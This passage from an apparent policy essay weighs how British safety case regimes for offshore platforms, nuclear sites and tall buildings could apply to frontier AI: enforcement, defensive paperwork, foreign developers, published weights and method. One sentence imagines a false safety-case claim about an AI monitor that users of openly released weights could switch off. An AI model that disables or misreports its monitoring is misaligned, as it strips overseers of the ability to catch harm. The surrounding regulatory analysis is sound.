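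Expert reviewers may be too lenient, because the people who understand frontier models often come from the companies that make them. In *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013), an earlier version of the Gulf of Mexico study, inspectors more familiar with an operator imposed lighter sanctions. Rotating reviewers between developers and sending them in teams would each help.

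Safety cases already deal with the risk that too much inspection can make companies passive, because the company must write the argument itself. Hopkins quotes James Watson, then head of the American offshore regulator, who planned very few government audits so that companies would not leave safety to officials. But without audits, the regulator cannot tell whether the company is managing itself well.

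### The Building Safety Act

Parliament's most recent safety case regime had powers from the beginning. After the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017, a review by Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, recommended safety cases for tall residential buildings. The *Building Safety Act 2022* introduced them in England for occupied buildings at least seven storeys or 18 metres high, and created a Building Safety Regulator.

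The people responsible for such a building must register it, assess the risks of fire and structural failure, and write a safety case report. The regulator then assesses the building and issues a certificate if satisfied that they are meeting their duties. If they are not, it can serve a compliance notice, and ignoring the notice can lead to two years in prison. The regime is stricter for new buildings, because construction cannot start until the regulator approves the plans.

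Thousands of people already lived in the existing towers, so Parliament could not sensibly make them unlawful to occupy until the regulator had accepted a safety case for each one. ONR has much the same problem at Sellafield. The Act instead lets a tribunal appoint a special manager to take over the safety duties of a landlord that has seriously failed in them, so that residents can stay. A similar power might be worth considering for an AI model that hospitals or power networks depend on, although few outsiders could take over the safety of a frontier model at short notice.

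The new regulator also showed that requiring permission causes delays when too few qualified people can grant it. It was supposed to decide on plans for new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many decisions took more than twice as long, and developers complained that this was holding up housing. The government has since moved the regulator from HSE to a separate body. A delay of several months would be a much bigger problem for an AI developer, whose model might be obsolete by the time it was approved.

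### Does liability produce paperwork?

Critics of enforcement worry that companies will write safety cases to satisfy lawyers and inspectors instead of their own engineers. Wilkinson gives good evidence for this. In the early years, HSE's inspectors pressed for a lot of detail, partly because vague statements are hard to enforce. The documents grew, and the operators' own staff found them less useful. The safety cases for some older nuclear installations ran to thousands of documents, and operators later wrote summaries to help their staff navigate them.

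The worst British example of defensive paperwork came from the military safety case regime, which had hardly any enforcement. Haddon-Cave (2017) described its safety cases as "big fat, glossy, consultant-produced documents" that gave people a false sense of security. A rule that somebody must produce a document seems to be enough to cause this problem. Enforcement can make the document longer, but it also gives inspectors the right to test equipment such as valves themselves rather than rely on the document.

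If a developer commits an offence whenever it departs from its safety case, it will be tempted to promise as little as possible, so the regulator needs the power to reject vague promises. If the law punishes only dishonesty and exposing people to avoidable risk, engineers have less reason to hide their doubts, because a safety case that admits uncertainty would be a defence.

### Foreign developers and published weights

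Most frontier developers are based outside Britain, but Britain could still enforce rules against them if something they value is within its reach. Courts were able to fine subsidiaries of Total, a French company, and ConocoPhillips, an American one, because their platforms stood in British waters and could not be moved. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be its British revenue, its London office or its contracts with essential services. British officials would find it hard to check a safety case if the test records and the engineers were all abroad, because an inspector could not walk into a laboratory in San Francisco. They would have to make access to the records a condition of selling in Britain, or rely on a foreign regulator.

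Published model weights are a more serious difficulty. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that keeps them private can withdraw a dangerous model within minutes of receiving an order, but a prohibition notice cannot recall published weights, because people all over the world may have copies. A regulator could still order hospitals, companies and hosting services to stop using the model, but criminals would ignore the order.

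In their daily work, offshore regulators rely mostly on powers they can use after operation begins. These powers lose much of their value for open models, so inspection and permission before release become more important. If a reviewer found the false claim about the monitor six weeks after an open release, they could do little more than warn the public, and anyone running a copy could already have switched the monitor off.

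### A fault in the method

Some specialists think the main problem with AI safety cases is how developers and researchers write them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with established practice in industries such as aerospace. It objects that developers typically write the safety case at the end of development and argue that the model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. Engineers also test the engine by firing birds into it, but that test is one step in a much longer safety argument.

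Feakins and colleagues want developers to start by listing hazards, and to record what they did about each one during training, at release and afterwards. For example, to address the danger that a model will help someone make a chemical weapon, the developer might first consider removing the relevant science from the training data, and explain why it could not remove everything. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk. A named person would have to accept that risk or pay for more precautions.

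They also found a basic fault in AISI's published template on cyber attacks, which could be enough on its own for a reviewer to reject a safety case. In one place, the template claims that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack and then gives evidence, without the argument that should connect the two.

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) agrees that method matters most. He expects a better process for writing safety cases to do more good than new notations or software. In the process he proposes, which is much like what Haddon-Cave had asked for, the writers look for ways the system might be unsafe.

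This criticism is persuasive, and developers could act on it now, without new legislation. But the law still matters. Feakins and colleagues note that other industries derive their safety requirements from regulations and agreed standards, which frontier AI lacks, and they leave it to future work to settle who should decide which hazards count.

Legal powers are also part of the reason offshore and nuclear engineers begin their safety arguments at the design stage, since regulators will ask to see them then. Most of the AI laws and proposals take effect at release, when a developer has already chosen its training data and spent most of its money. Even the American SAFE AI draft would involve officials only after most of the training was over.
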